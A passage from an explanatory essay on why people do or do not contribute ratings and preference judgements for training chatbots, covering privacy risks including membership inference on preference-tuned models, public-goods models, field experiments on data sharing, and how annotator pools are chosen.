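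Such a pattern probably reveals opinions better than it reveals age or gender. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) finds that annotators' demographics have limited influence on their judgements, and cites a study with similar results where attitudes towards the subject mattered more. Identity seems to matter most when the text is about it, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic content.

### Finding a judgement in a trained model

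The trained model could also expose contributors. Researchers test for this with membership inference attacks, in which they try to infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) ran such attacks on models tuned with preference data.

They compared two tuning methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) tunes a language model on a reward model's scores, as in the last step of RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the language model without a reward model, making each chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

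The attack compares the tuned model with a copy from before tuning. For each answer in a pair, it divides the probability that the tuned model would write that answer by the probability that the earlier copy would. It then subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the chosen answer's. A large difference suggests the developer trained on the pair.

The table shows the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random pair from the training data than to a random pair from outside it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

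| Language model | Preference data | Tuned with DPO | Tuned with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 (smaller and older) | Stack Exchange answers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | Film reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The attack did barely better than guessing on models trained with PPO, which never trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. It also did poorly against Mistral-7B trained with DPO on film reviews, where the task was to write positive reviews. Feng and colleagues think a capable model can learn this without memorising examples.

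*From Representation to Readout* (2026) found a similar contrast in models trained on maths problems. Models trained to imitate worked solutions kept a far stronger trace of individual problems than models rewarded only for the right final answer.

Even an attack that scores 0.93 can produce many false alarms. An attack with that score might detect 67% of the training pairs and wrongly flag 5% of the others. Suppose someone tests 10,000 pairs, of which 100 were in the training data. The attack would flag 67 of those and 495 others, so only about 12% of the flagged pairs would be training pairs.

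The attacker also needs the request, both answers and the earlier copy of the model. The public can download that copy for some models, but not for most commercial ones. Feng and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit. They didn't test whether an attacker could connect a pair to a person. Their Stack Exchange preferences came from vote totals, and their film-review preferences came from how positive the text was. An attacker who already has someone's private conversation learns little more by discovering that a developer trained on it. For most contributors, a company's stored copy or a published dataset is probably a greater danger than the model.

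### A bare vote and a rated conversation

What a rating adds to a contributor's exposure depends on what the recipient already has.

| Judgement | What the recipient already has | What the judgement adds |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator compares two answers that a developer supplies | The request and both answers | An opinion |
| A visitor votes on Arena or compar:IA | The conversation | An opinion |
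| A ChatGPT user who allows training clicks a thumbs-up | The conversation and permission to train on it | An opinion |
| A ChatGPT user who has opted out of training clicks a thumbs-up | The conversation, without permission to train on it | An opinion and permission to train on the whole conversation |

In the first three cases, the judgement is little more than a vote. Any serious privacy decision comes earlier, when the person decides whether to type something private. Someone who doesn't want strangers to read about their illness will probably not ask about it on Arena, so their vote is missing even though they never declined to vote.

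Privacy concerns should discourage ratings most in the fourth case, because people who opt out of training presumably care more than most about keeping their conversations private. But some users probably don't realise what clicking a rating does, so they may rate more than they would if they knew.

### Appeals to the public benefit

Without an experiment on chatbot ratings, the nearest evidence comes from requests for other personal data.

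Ackfeld, Rohloff and Rzepka (2021), in *Increasing personal data contributions for the greater public good*, ran a field experiment on openHPI, a free German site for online computing courses. Users could fill in 11 optional profile fields, such as age, employer and education. The site used this information to improve its courses. Before the experiment, 48% of users had filled in at least one field, and the average was 2.6 fields.

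The researchers randomly assigned 6,155 active users to see one of three pop-up messages. The first asked them to complete their profile. The second added that this would help the site improve its free courses for the whole community. The third also said that other users couldn't see the profile and that the site would use the data only for research and improvements.

Two weeks later, users who had seen the simple request averaged about 3.5 completed fields. The public-benefit message raised this by 0.18 fields, or 5.3%, and the message that added the privacy assurance raised it by 0.22, or 6.4%. The assurance itself added about 0.04 fields, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.65). Based on that p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.13 fields to a gain of 0.21. The experiment provides little evidence that privacy matters as much as the public benefit,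 though it can't rule that out.

Independent raters judged four fields to be the most sensitive: employer, education, work experience and job position. Both longer messages raised the share of users with at least one of these by 2.3 percentage points, while neither had a significant effect on the equivalent share for the other fields. The increase was the same with and without the privacy assurance, so the appeal to the public benefit must account for it.

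Ackfeld and colleagues also report that the data became more diverse, especially after the message with the privacy assurance. The proportion of women among users who gave their gender rose by 2.4 percentage points in that group, but it also rose by 2.0 points among users who saw only the simple request, so most of the change probably had nothing to do with privacy. The proportion of department heads is better evidence of a privacy effect, since it rose by 2.9 points with the assurance and by 0.8 points with the simple request. The researchers made many of these before-and-after comparisons within each group, so a few large differences could arise by chance.

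The users may not have been very worried about privacy to begin with. The site was non-profit, and only three people clicked the link to its data protection rules. A similar assurance from a company that sells a chatbot could have a larger effect, if people believed it.

The simple request may have had a larger effect than either addition to it. In the group that saw only the request, the average profile grew by almost one field, although some of those users might have updated their profiles anyway. If the request caused most of that growth, many fields had been empty because nobody had recently asked users to fill them in.

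### The risk of a leak

Hillebrand and Hornuf (2021), in *The Social Dilemma of Big Data*, varied the privacy risk directly in a hypothetical scenario. They asked 1,696 Americans to imagine uploading personal data to a database that would power a digital assistant for greener or healthier living. Each person read that the risk of a leak was 0.001%, 10% or 20%, then rated their willingness to contribute from 1 to 100.

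The average was 57.6 at the lowest risk, 52.4 at 10% and 52.9 at 20%. People seem to have distinguished almost no risk from some risk, but not 10% from 20%. The drop is small for such a large increase in risk. The description of the lowest risk was also confusing, because it equated 0.001% with 1 person in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

Hillebrand and Hornuf also varied the benefit. Some participants read that the assistant would cut each user's carbon emissions by 10%, others by 30% or 50%. In the health version, the benefit was one, three or five fewer days of illness a year. Willingness to contribute didn't change with the size of the benefit.

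The researchers found that participants hadn't perceived the three levels of benefit as different, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a benefit they recognise as larger. The result therefore doesn't establish free-riding, although free-riding would be plausible because each person's own data makes almost no difference to whether the assistant works.

Participants also cared who ran the database. When they divided 100 points among three possible operators, they gave an average of 33.8 to a government agency, 33.1 to a university and 29.5 to a large technology company. They considered the company the most skilled of the three and the least trustworthy. Most chatbot ratings go to companies, so distrust may add to the privacy cost of giving them.

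### Two kinds of transparency

Real decisions are more informative than hypothetical ones. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (Berke, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports on 6,325 people who downloaded their Amazon purchase records from 2018 onwards to their own computers. The researchers then asked them to share the records, which might become public. All participants saw a list of the types of information in the records, such as dates, prices and product names, and received their basic pay whether or not they shared. Overall, 79.4% agreed to share.

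Half of the participants also saw every row of their own data before deciding. This raised the odds of sharing by 45%, equivalent to an increase from 77% to about 83%. A 50-cent bonus also increased sharing, from 76.5% to 83.0% among people who didn't see their data, but a 5-cent bonus made no significant difference. Among people who both saw their data and were offered 50 cents, 88.8% shared it.

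Another group read an appeal to help "democratize access" to the data "as a public good". The appeal had no significant effect on its own, while the public-benefit message on openHPI had a small one. Neither result suggests that telling people about the public benefit would greatly increase the supply of data.

Transparency had the opposite effect in an experiment from Homolka's *Experimental Investigations on Teamwork, Fundraising and Privacy Concerns* (2021). In an online survey, 264 students at a German university answered questions about misconduct such as theft, drunk driving and cheating in exams. They could then enter a draw for two €50 vouchers by giving their name, student number and email address.

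On the first page, some students read general information about the research institute. Others read that the institute would anonymise their answers, analyse them and publish the results. All of them could read the same full rules through a link, and their data was handled in the same way. The proportion who refused to identify themselves was 13.0% among those who read the general information and 34.3% among those who read the explanation, although Homolka had expected the explanation to reassure people.

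About a quarter of participants refused with or without the explanation when the page began by saying that the new EU data protection law had forced the institute to inform them. Homolka's groups were small (9 of 69 students refused in one and 23 of 67 in the other), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The two experiments gave people different kinds of information. Berke and colleagues showed participants the exact records they would hand over, which may have looked more ordinary than they had feared. Homolka told students what would happen to their answers just before asking them to admit to misconduct, which may have made them think about a risk they would otherwise have ignored.

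A chatbot could show users exactly what clicking thumbs-up would send. The effect would probably depend on the conversation. It might reassure someone who had asked for a poem about goldfish but discourage someone who had described a rash from clicking.

### What people say and what they do

People often express more concern about privacy in surveys than their behaviour suggests, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Berke and colleagues tried to measure it by asking people who had refused to share their records whether they would share them for a larger bonus. If the trend in the real offers had continued beyond 50 cents, each extra dollar would have raised the share rate by 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points in the hypothetical offers.

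This comparison probably exaggerates the paradox. The hypothetical questions went only to people who had just said no. Some may have repeated their answer to be consistent, and none of them had anything to gain by saying yes.

Some people seem to have firm limits. In the study, 5.2% of participants said they wouldn't share their purchase records for any amount. The proportion in the general population is probably higher, because the researchers recruited people who were willing to download their records. Only 64% of those who answered an initial questionnaire were both eligible and interested.

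Homolka asked students what payment would be fair for their data. The answers ranged from nothing to €9,999 and didn't reliably predict who would identify themselves. About 200 students gave their details for a chance at €100 in vouchers, which made each entry worth about 50 cents. People may have no settled price for their data. If so, their survey answers are weak evidence of how a privacy cost would affect their ratings.

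But people who shared their Amazon records had roughly three to four times the odds of approving of various uses of such data, compared with those who didn't share. They gave these opinions after deciding whether to share, so some may have been justifying their choice. Women were more likely than men to share their records but less likely to approve of companies selling such data. Sharing data with researchers is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't care about privacy in general.

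### When people share too much

The theory of public goods predicts that people will share too little. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion, that people share too much, for a market in which others bear part of the privacy cost. In its model, a platform pays users for data, and each person's data also helps the platform predict things about other people.

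Suppose Ana's data reveals everything about her and, because Ben has similar tastes, 80% of what there is to know about him. Full knowledge of either person is worth $4 to the platform. Being fully known would cost Ana $1 and Ben $10.

| | Gain to the platform | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana's data reveals about Ana | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| What Ana's data reveals about Ben | $3.20 | $8.00 |
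| Total | $7.20 | $9.00 |

The platform can easily cover Ana's $1 cost, so she sells. Together the three lose $1.80, and Ben can't prevent it by refusing to sell his own data.

The leak also pushes down the price of data. Suppose Ben's cost of being fully known is $3, so he wouldn't sell for less on his own. Once Ana has sold, only 20% of his privacy is left to protect, so he will accept 60 cents. A low price can mean that people have already lost most of their privacy, even if they value it highly. Amazon already had people's purchase records, which may be one reason so many shared them for so little.

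The same contribution can both help and harm other people. Suppose the doctor review that cost $6 and was worth $20 to the district also revealed a relative's condition, imposing a $15 privacy cost on that relative. The total cost would be $21, so the district would be better off without the review. Whether people share too much or too little depends on whether a contribution does others more good than harm.

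For a bare vote, the good probably outweighs the harm, so the theory of under-provision fits this case better. A vote on two goldfish poems helps a developer predict what other people will like, including people who never vote. The same kind of prediction hurts Ben, but here it gives other users a better answer. The reward model is also trained to predict people's tastes in general, which doesn't require their identities.

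The balance could change if a company kept each person's votes and used them to predict the opinions of similar people. It might use those predictions to target advertising or make its chatbot more persuasive. Other people's votes would then impose a privacy cost on non-voters, who could become worse off as the number of votes grew.

Over-sharing is most likely when a rating passes on a whole conversation. People ask chatbots about a partner's drinking, a child's diagnosis or a dispute with a colleague. The person who clicks the thumbs-up decides for everyone mentioned in the conversation, and the others usually don't know the conversation exists. A chatbot's developer could therefore receive too few ratings and still receive too many transcripts.

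### How many ratings are missing, and which ones

The experiments give a rough idea of how much privacy could affect total contributions. The table compares the four results by how much more people shared, or said they would share, under the more favourable condition.

| Study | More favourable condition | Increase in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Ackfeld and colleagues | A privacy assurance | About 1%, possibly zero |
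| Berke and colleagues | A view of one's own data | About 8% |
| Hillebrand and Hornuf | A leak risk of 0.001% instead of 10% | About 10% |
| Homolka | No explanation of how the institute uses the data | About 32% |

Even the largest effect would barely change how often people react to a chatbot's answers. An increase of 32% would raise the share of Meta AI's messages that receive a heart from 0.1% to 0.13%. This calculation may understate the effect of privacy, because sharing in Homolka's study was already common and had limited room to grow. Comparing odds avoids this problem. The odds of sharing were 3.5 times as high without the explanation, and the same change would raise the rate of hearts to only about 0.35%.

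None of these experiments removed the privacy cost completely, and people with the strongest concerns may never have taken part. The effect could be larger for the most private conversations. But the evidence doesn't suggest that privacy explains most of the missing contributions. In the 100-user example, removing the extra privacy cost closed only a small part of the gap, unless privacy made up nearly the whole cost of rating. openHPI's experience and the interviews about chatbot feedback suggest that attention and effort matter as well.

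Privacy could still have a large effect on which ratings are missing. Suppose 10% of conversations are sensitive, and people rate them a quarter as often as other conversations. The total number of ratings is then only 7.5% lower than if people rated all conversations equally often. But 75% of the ratings of sensitive conversations are missing, so these conversations account for 2.7% of all ratings instead of 10%. The reward model would have far fewer ratings to learn from on subjects such as illness, debt and grief.

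The four-to-one difference is invented, and the real one may be smaller. On openHPI, users had initially filled in about 24% of the sensitive fields and 30% of the others, excluding two fields the site had just added. The sensitive fields were less private than many chatbot conversations, and some users may have left the employer's name blank because they had no employer.

Missing groups of people may distort the data less than missing topics. In the purchase-record study, Asian participants had 43% lower odds of sharing than white participants. If 80% of white participants shared, about 70% of Asian participants would have. Their share of the dataset would fall from 8.7% to about 7.6%, which a developer could correct by giving their data slightly more weight. The gap may also do little harm if demographic groups mostly agree about which answers are better.

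This correction isn't possible for ratings that hardly anyone gives. The findings in *Beyond Demographics* suggest that people's identities affect their judgements most on subjects that concern those identities. Ratings on these subjects are also likely to reveal the most about the rater. For example, a gay teenager who asks a chatbot how to come out to religious parents has an unusually informed opinion of the answer, but also more reason than most people to keep it private.

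## Motives that the basic model leaves out

Neither free-riding nor privacy explains why anyone rates an answer at all. In the 100-user example, each user gives a little feedback because it slightly improves their own chatbot. With 100 million identical users, the same calculation predicts that each would rate one conversation in 10,000. Even those few ratings are unlikely to come from a wish to improve the chatbot by an amount too small to notice. People must get some other benefit from rating, and some of the model's predictions no longer hold once that benefit is included.

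### Satisfaction from giving

Andreoni, who had shown that givers should become rare in a large population, suggested in 1990 that people enjoy the act of giving itself, a private benefit he called warm glow. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) lists warm glow among the reasons people answer strangers' questions online, alongside practice, reputation and the wish to help.

Adding warm glow to the 100-user example gives

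U_i = ln G + aλ_i − cλ_i²/2

where *a* is the satisfaction from each unit given, whatever the gift achieves. A user now stops where 1/G + a = cλ_i. The table compares the basic model with one in which *a* is 0.2. The cost *c* is 1 for everyone, except in the last row, where it starts at 4 for half the users.

| | Basic model | With warm glow |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's giving, with 100 users | 0.10 | 0.24 |
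| Each user's giving, with 10,000 users | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Drop in 100 users' total giving if a developer buys 10 units | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Rise in 100 users' total giving if the extra privacy cost disappears | 2.1 | 7.8 |

People who give for the satisfaction of it respond little to how much others give, the size of the group, or the judgements that a developer buys. Privacy matters more than in the basic model, because nobody gives less when others start to give more. The group still under-provides, since the 100 users supply only 24 units and would be best off as a group if everyone gave the maximum of 1.

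The same term can stand for other private benefits of contributing. On Arena, voting satisfies a visitor's curiosity about which models wrote the answers. On MovieLens, a free site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, people who rate films get better recommendations. *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities* (Chen, Harper and colleagues, 2009) models a MovieLens user's benefit as the quality of the recommendations plus the fun of rating, minus the time it takes. Each additional rating improves the user's own recommendations less than the one before.

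Private benefits increase the number of ratings but do not steer people towards the ones that others need. Nearly 50,000 MovieLens users had rated *Pulp Fiction*, while more than a fifth of the films had too few ratings for accurate predictions. Rating an obscure film helps other people most, but finding one to rate takes longer, and rating it usually improves the rater's own recommendations less than rating a popular film that divides opinion.

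### Giving in the laboratory

Players in the linear game always earn more by keeping their money, yet they give a good deal of it away. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West combined data from 237 such games, which had 17,940 players in total. On average, players gave 49% of their money in the first round. Giving then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, which would bring it to about 27% by the tenth round.

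Many economists explain this pattern by conditional cooperation, which means contributing if others do. Players start by contributing about as much as they expect others to, then give less when they find that some members contribute little.

Burton-Chellew and West think that many players are simply confused at first and learn from their earnings that giving doesn't pay. That lesson is easier to learn when a player's earnings depend heavily on the player's own choice. They measure this influence as

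influence = (1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m(n − 1))

where *n* is the number of players and *m* is what each of them receives from a dollar given. In Ledyard's game, four students have $5 each and *m* is 0.5. A student's own giving can cost that student at most $2.50, while the other three can add up to $7.50, so the student's influence is 25%.

Across the 237 games, giving fell faster where players had more influence. Burton-Chellew and West also ran a version in which players put money into a "black box" without knowing that other people were involved, so they couldn't have been matching what others gave. With an influence of 43%, giving fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. With an influence of 11% or 12%, it ended just above 50%. They also looked at ten games in which giving everything was best for the giver as well as the group. Players began by giving only 66% in these games, which generosity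 can't explain.

Confusion therefore seems to account for some of the giving, but how much is disputed. Early studies estimated that around half of players were confused, while later studies that accounted for players' expectations put the share at 4% to 10%. Either way, the 49% starting figure is a poor guide to how generous people will be with ratings, because laboratory players have to make a choice every round, whereas chatbot users can ignore the button. Users who do click also get no earnings afterwards from which to learn that they would have been better off not clicking.

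### Matching other users

Conditional cooperation can be added to the 100-user example as discomfort at being out of step:

U_i = ln G − cλ_i²/2 − k|λ_i − λ̄|

Here λ̄ is the average that the other users give, and *k* is how much a user dislikes differing from it. If *c* is 1 and *k* is 0.2, any common level of giving between about 0.04 and 0.24 is an equilibrium, instead of just one level. The same 100 people could therefore supply anywhere from about 4 to 24 units in total, depending on what they expect one another to give.

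A dislike of giving more or less than others also reverses how a user responds to their giving. If everyone else raises their giving from 0.1 to 0.2, a user with this dislike goes up to 0.2 too, while a user in the basic model cuts back to about 0.05.

In 2005, Chen and colleagues tested whether comparing 398 MovieLens users with their peers changed how many films they rated. One randomly chosen group received an email that compared the number of films they had rated with the median for users who had joined at about the same time. A control group received an email about their own ratings only. Over the following month, users below the median rated 530% more films than in the month before the study, and users above it rated 62% fewer.

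Only the increase among users below the median is good evidence of matching. It was significantly larger than the change among similar users in the control group, whereas the decrease was not distinguishable from the control group's (p = 0.41). People tend to slow down after an unusually busy month anyway. Users below the median may also have rated more for a private reason, because they concluded that they were missing out on better recommendations.

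Another group learned how their net benefit from MovieLens, after subtracting their time and effort, compared with the average user's. Those who were above average mainly turned to activities that helped others, such as correcting the film database. This suggests that some people give more when they learn they have been getting more than their share.

The experiment resembles preference data collection in one important way, since contributing is quick. The typical user took nine seconds to rate a popular film. But the participants were already keen, because Chen and colleagues invited 1,966 people who had each rated at least 30 films, and those who agreed to take part had rated more than those who didn't. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who have never rated anything.

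### An audience and a sign of approval

*Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) studied Chinese Wikipedia after a block cut off many of its users. Contributors who could still reach the site contributed 42.8% less on average. The basic model predicts that they would contribute more. If half of the 100 chatbot users disappeared, each remaining user would raise their contribution from 0.10 to 0.14 to make up for some of the loss.

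Zhang and Zhu attribute the fall to social benefits that increase with both a person's contribution and the size of the group. We can add these benefits to the example with a term such as snλ_i, where *n* is the number of users and *s* is the value of being noticed by one of them. People now give more in a larger group. If *s* is 0.002, each user gives 0.24 in a group of 100 and 0.20 in a group of 50. The value of an audience presumably stops growing with its size at some point.

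The block removed fellow editors as well as readers, so the remaining editors might have done less simply because they had fewer new articles to correct and fewer people to argue with. Either way, the result contradicts the prediction that people give less in larger groups, at least for work they do together and in public.

Small signs of approval can also encourage people to contribute. In 2022, Wachs and colleagues randomly gave some newly posted questions on Stack Overflow one or two anonymous upvotes. Their final sample had 22,856 users. Over the next four weeks, 28.8% of users who received an upvote asked another question and 18.4% answered someone else's, compared with 27.1% and 16.3% of those who didn't. A second upvote had no detectable additional effect. After 12 weeks, the effect on asking had faded, but users who had received an upvote were still 6.4% more likely to have answered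 a question.

About a third of the planned sample dropped out, mostly because people deleted their questions, and the losses were heavier in the control group. When Wachs and colleagues made worst-case assumptions about the missing users, the effects of a single upvote on asking and answering both stayed above zero, but the separate effects for everyone who received upvotes did not.

An upvote also makes a question more visible, which brings in answers. Wachs and colleagues estimate that receiving an answer could account for up to about 65% of the upvote's effect on answering others, but at most 20% of its effect on asking again. People who have been helped may want to help someone else, or may come to feel that they belong to the site. Reading the answer may also get them into the habit of visiting.

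Public recognition seems to have larger effects. Wachs and colleagues cite experiments on Wikipedia in which symbolic awards kept about 20% more editors active, and tokens of thanks from other editors raised productivity by 60%.

### Whether willing volunteers give good ratings

A motive can affect the quality of ratings as well as their number. In *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas* (Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues, 2023), people played an online game in which they collected coins on islands and travelled between them on nine types of ferry. Faster ferries left more time for collecting coins. After a ride, players could rate the ferry to help others. They did so on 35% of turns without a reward and on 70% when each rating earned a small bonus.

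The players who rated more because of the bonus were more accurate. The ferries' real speeds explained 44% of the variation in the scores they gave, compared with 20% for players whom the bonus didn't influence. The bonus improved the ratings mainly by changing who gave them, because the players who responded to it were about as accurate without it. A simulation based on the real scores took about 80 rounds to settle half of the ferry comparisons with the bonus and more than 500 without it.

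Eager volunteers tended to give high scores. High scores alone wouldn't make them less accurate by this measure, because adding a point to every score leaves the pattern unchanged, so they must have distinguished less between fast and slow ferries. In a follow-up with 131 players, those who scored higher on a test of altruism also rated less accurately.

Tchernichovski and colleagues caution that they can't infer the players' motives from how often the players rated. All the players were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, and those who responded to the bonus may have been paying closer attention. Ratings of a ferry's speed can also be checked against its true speed, but there is no true quality against which to check ratings of a poem. Still, the result suggests that someone who clicks thumbs-up on nearly everything may teach a reward model little, even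 if they mean well.

Ratings from reluctant people don't always help, though. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) reports a large experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon for reviewing places that had no reviews. The extra reviews tended to be more negative than unprompted ones, much as in the ferry game, but they had no detectable effect on total nights booked or revenue. They also didn't lead to better matches between guests and hosts, and measures of the quality of guests' stays fell.

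### When a company profits

Chatbot users may dislike giving free help to a company that makes money from it. If this resentment cancels half of the satisfaction from giving in the warm-glow example, *a* drops from 0.2 to 0.1 and the total falls from 24 units to 16.

A laboratory experiment at the University of Cologne tested whether a profiting outsider has this effect. The 192 participants played in groups with four active members, each of whom received ten sheets of paper. In some groups, the sheets contained simple personal questions, and each answer counted as a contribution. In others, members contributed by writing the word "group" on a neutral token sheet. Every contribution paid 24 cents to each of the other three members and nothing to the person who made it. Half of the versions of the experiment included a "big player" who couldn't contribute but received 72 cents for every contribution.

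The big player's presence significantly reduced contributions of tokens (p = 0.0006) but had no detectable effect on contributions of personal information (p = 0.90). When there was a big player, people gave significantly more information than tokens, although the effort and the payments were nearly the same. The experiment doesn't establish why, but people may not think of answering a question about themselves as a payment, and so may not ask who profits.

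The conditions were unusually favourable to contributing. It cost no money, the questions were easy, and the researchers promised not to reveal the answers or use them for anything else. The big player received money but never saw what anyone had written. In every version, most people contributed all ten sheets, and with only 192 participants across four versions, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It shows that profit alone doesn't necessarily put people off giving harmless information, but not how they would respond if a company also kept the information.

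Photographers reacted very differently when their work became training data. In August 2020, Unsplash, a site where people share photographs that anyone can use for free, released a dataset based on 25,000 nature photographs, which companies could use to train AI. The photographers received no payment and could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts.

Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared 8,298 photographers whose work was in the dataset with 3,754 whose photographs met the same criteria but weren't included. Photographers in the dataset had been uploading about three pictures a month, and the release reduced this by an estimated 1.1, or 38%. They were also a little under one percentage point more likely to have left the site by May 2023.

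This estimate may be too high, because photographers in the control group had been uploading only about one picture a month. If both groups had lost a third of their activity for unrelated reasons, the control group would have dropped by 0.33 pictures and the other group by 1, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the difference of 0.67 to the dataset. In the study's favour, the gap between the groups had been steady for 18 months and narrowed as soon as Unsplash created the dataset. Peukert and colleagues also found a decline with a logarithmic measure, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

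The drop was about 1.2 pictures a month among photographers with professional equipment and 0.7 among the rest. It was larger still among photographers who advertised for work, and it grew after AI image generators became widely known. Fear of competition probably explains part of the drop. It is less likely to explain why people without professional equipment also cut back. They may have objected to losing control over their pictures.

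### Which motives apply to preference data

Self-expression and curiosity are the most likely motives for quick, unpaid judgements, because people satisfy them just by clicking. Self-expression may explain the hearts that Meta AI's users attach to friendly goodbyes, and curiosity may explain votes on Arena and compar:IA. Enjoyment similarly motivates people to do longer tasks, according to most of the OpenAssistant volunteers who answered the project's survey. If these motives dominate, the warm-glow model should predict ratings better than the basic model.

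The prospect of a better service motivates raters more on MovieLens than on most chatbots. A film rating changes the rater's own recommendations, while a thumbs-up mostly helps train a future model that everyone shares. A chatbot that visibly adapted to each user's ratings would strengthen this motive, but it would need to keep a record of each user's tastes.

Recognition can motivate people only if someone notices their contribution. Other users don't see a thumbs-up on ChatGPT, so the findings from Wikipedia and Stack Overflow don't easily apply to it. Those findings also concern writing, which takes far more effort than a click. They are more relevant to a project like OpenAssistant, which credited its volunteers publicly.

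Chatbot users can't match other people's contributions either, because they don't know how often others rate responses. A developer could tell them, as MovieLens told its users, but the true figure might discourage them. If reactions are as rare elsewhere as they are on Meta AI, most users would learn that very few people give ratings. In the matching model, that would help keep contributions at the low end of the possible range.

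The Cologne experiment is better evidence about resentment of a company's profits when users rate harmless conversations, which is almost no burden to them. The Unsplash study is more relevant to skilled volunteers, such as illustrators who judge AI-made pictures or programmers who correct AI-written code, because the developer may use their expertise to compete with them.

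## Whether the smart-city trade-offs hold for annotator pools

Paid annotators judge answers for money, so they don't need curiosity or warm glow to motivate them. But a developer still has to decide whom to pay and how much to find out about them, much as the central program chose contributors in the smart-city simulations. Bennati and colleagues found that central choice was the cheapest and most reliable strategy, while local choice kept more people's data private. They attributed these trade-offs to the strategies themselves, and thought the design might suit any similar "data-rich application relying on user contributions". An annotator pool loosely fits that description. Nobody appears to have tried the strategies on one, so judging whether the trade-offs hold means comparing the model's assumptions with evidence about real pools.

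### Checking the assumptions

In the simulations, every user gains from a working service, and nobody repays contributors for their costs. A paid annotator's payoff is simpler:

payoff = wage − cost of judging

Suppose an annotator earns $2 for a comparison and values the time and privacy given up at $1.20. The annotator gains 80 cents by doing the comparison, whatever the other annotators do. Leaving it to someone else earns nothing, so the annotator has no reason to free-ride. Developers still might free-ride by waiting for a rival to release a dataset instead of paying for their own.

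Some annotators may get no benefit from the model. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) reports judgements from 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries. About one in six didn't report ever having used a language model when the study ran in late 2023, though that share is presumably much lower today. Kirk and colleagues also note that people who supply feedback don't typically share in the profits from it.

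Bennati and colleagues assume that nobody can falsify a contribution. A sensor measures a car's speed, but an annotator can click at random or copy an AI model's verdict. Paid annotators have a reason to copy, because an AI model's judgement costs a tiny fraction of what a human one sells for, but some OpenAssistant volunteers copied ChatGPT without being paid. Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from submitting AI-written text. The Community Alignment project used attention tests and audited annotators' written explanations, which give an auditor much more to check than a click alone.

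If six of 11 annotators copy an AI model that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, because those six votes always win. A majority of 11 independent annotators with the same accuracy would be right 92% of the time. The copied votes also agree with one another, which makes the data look more reliable. A project that keeps only the judgements that agree most, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, would tend to keep the copies.

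Disagreement is also a poor test of honesty. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and the annotators who produced the HH-RLHF judgements agreed only about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons, when guessing would have given 50%. Anthropic screened annotators by their writing rather than their choices, on the theory that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of answers.

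The smart-city model adds up the value of everyone's contributions. Bennati and colleagues recognise that two readings from the same traffic jam partly repeat each other, but their data didn't include the cars' locations. Judgements repeat one another when annotators share the same leanings. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent people a group of *n* is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how closely the members' answers move together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.3, ten people are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only about 3.3. Adding one person whose answers are unrelated to the others' would raise the first figure to 3.7, which is more than adding 90 people like the first ten would achieve.

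Preference data also rarely has a sharp threshold. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models' accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data improved accuracy by about the same amount. The benefit in the 100-user example has the same shape. No annotator is like Dan, the driver whose data could decide whether the traffic map worked. Buyers do set quotas, such as the 300 people that Kirk and colleagues needed for a sample representative of the UK or the US, but a buyer who falls one short can pay one more person.

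Annotators can also talk to one another, unlike the simulated users. Anthropic invited its preferred workers to a shared chat channel where they could report problems. When workers pointed out that one type of model took longer to answer, Anthropic raised their pay.

### Who chooses the annotators

A developer that picks annotators, sets the questions and supplies the answers resembles the central program. A site where any eligible person can take a task is closer to local choice. Someone who stays with a site as long as it pays about as well as usual behaves much like a program that uses aspiration learning. Someone who accepts questions about recipes but skips those about their own illness is more like a program that uses Q-learning, which takes the current privacy cost into account.

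Even then, annotators choose only among the tasks on offer. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that a project manager or client often decides which values a dataset should prioritise.

Anthropic's project combined workers' self-selection with central selection. It invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers chose how much to contribute, and roughly 20 of the most prolific supplied about 80% of the data at that stage. Anthropic then reviewed how sophisticated and varied those people's conversations were, and drew up a list of workers to keep.

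Those 20 people supplied an average of 4% of the data each, which limits how many people's tastes the data can represent. One common measure of the effective number of contributors is 1 divided by the sum of everyone's squared shares. Twenty people with 4% each give 1 / (20 × 0.04²), or about 31, and the true figure can't be higher, however many others supplied the remaining 20%. The pool was also demographically narrow. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that all of Anthropic's annotators lived in the US, 68% were white, and about 80% were 45 or younger.

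Later projects spread the work more widely. The table uses figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, with the averages calculated from them.

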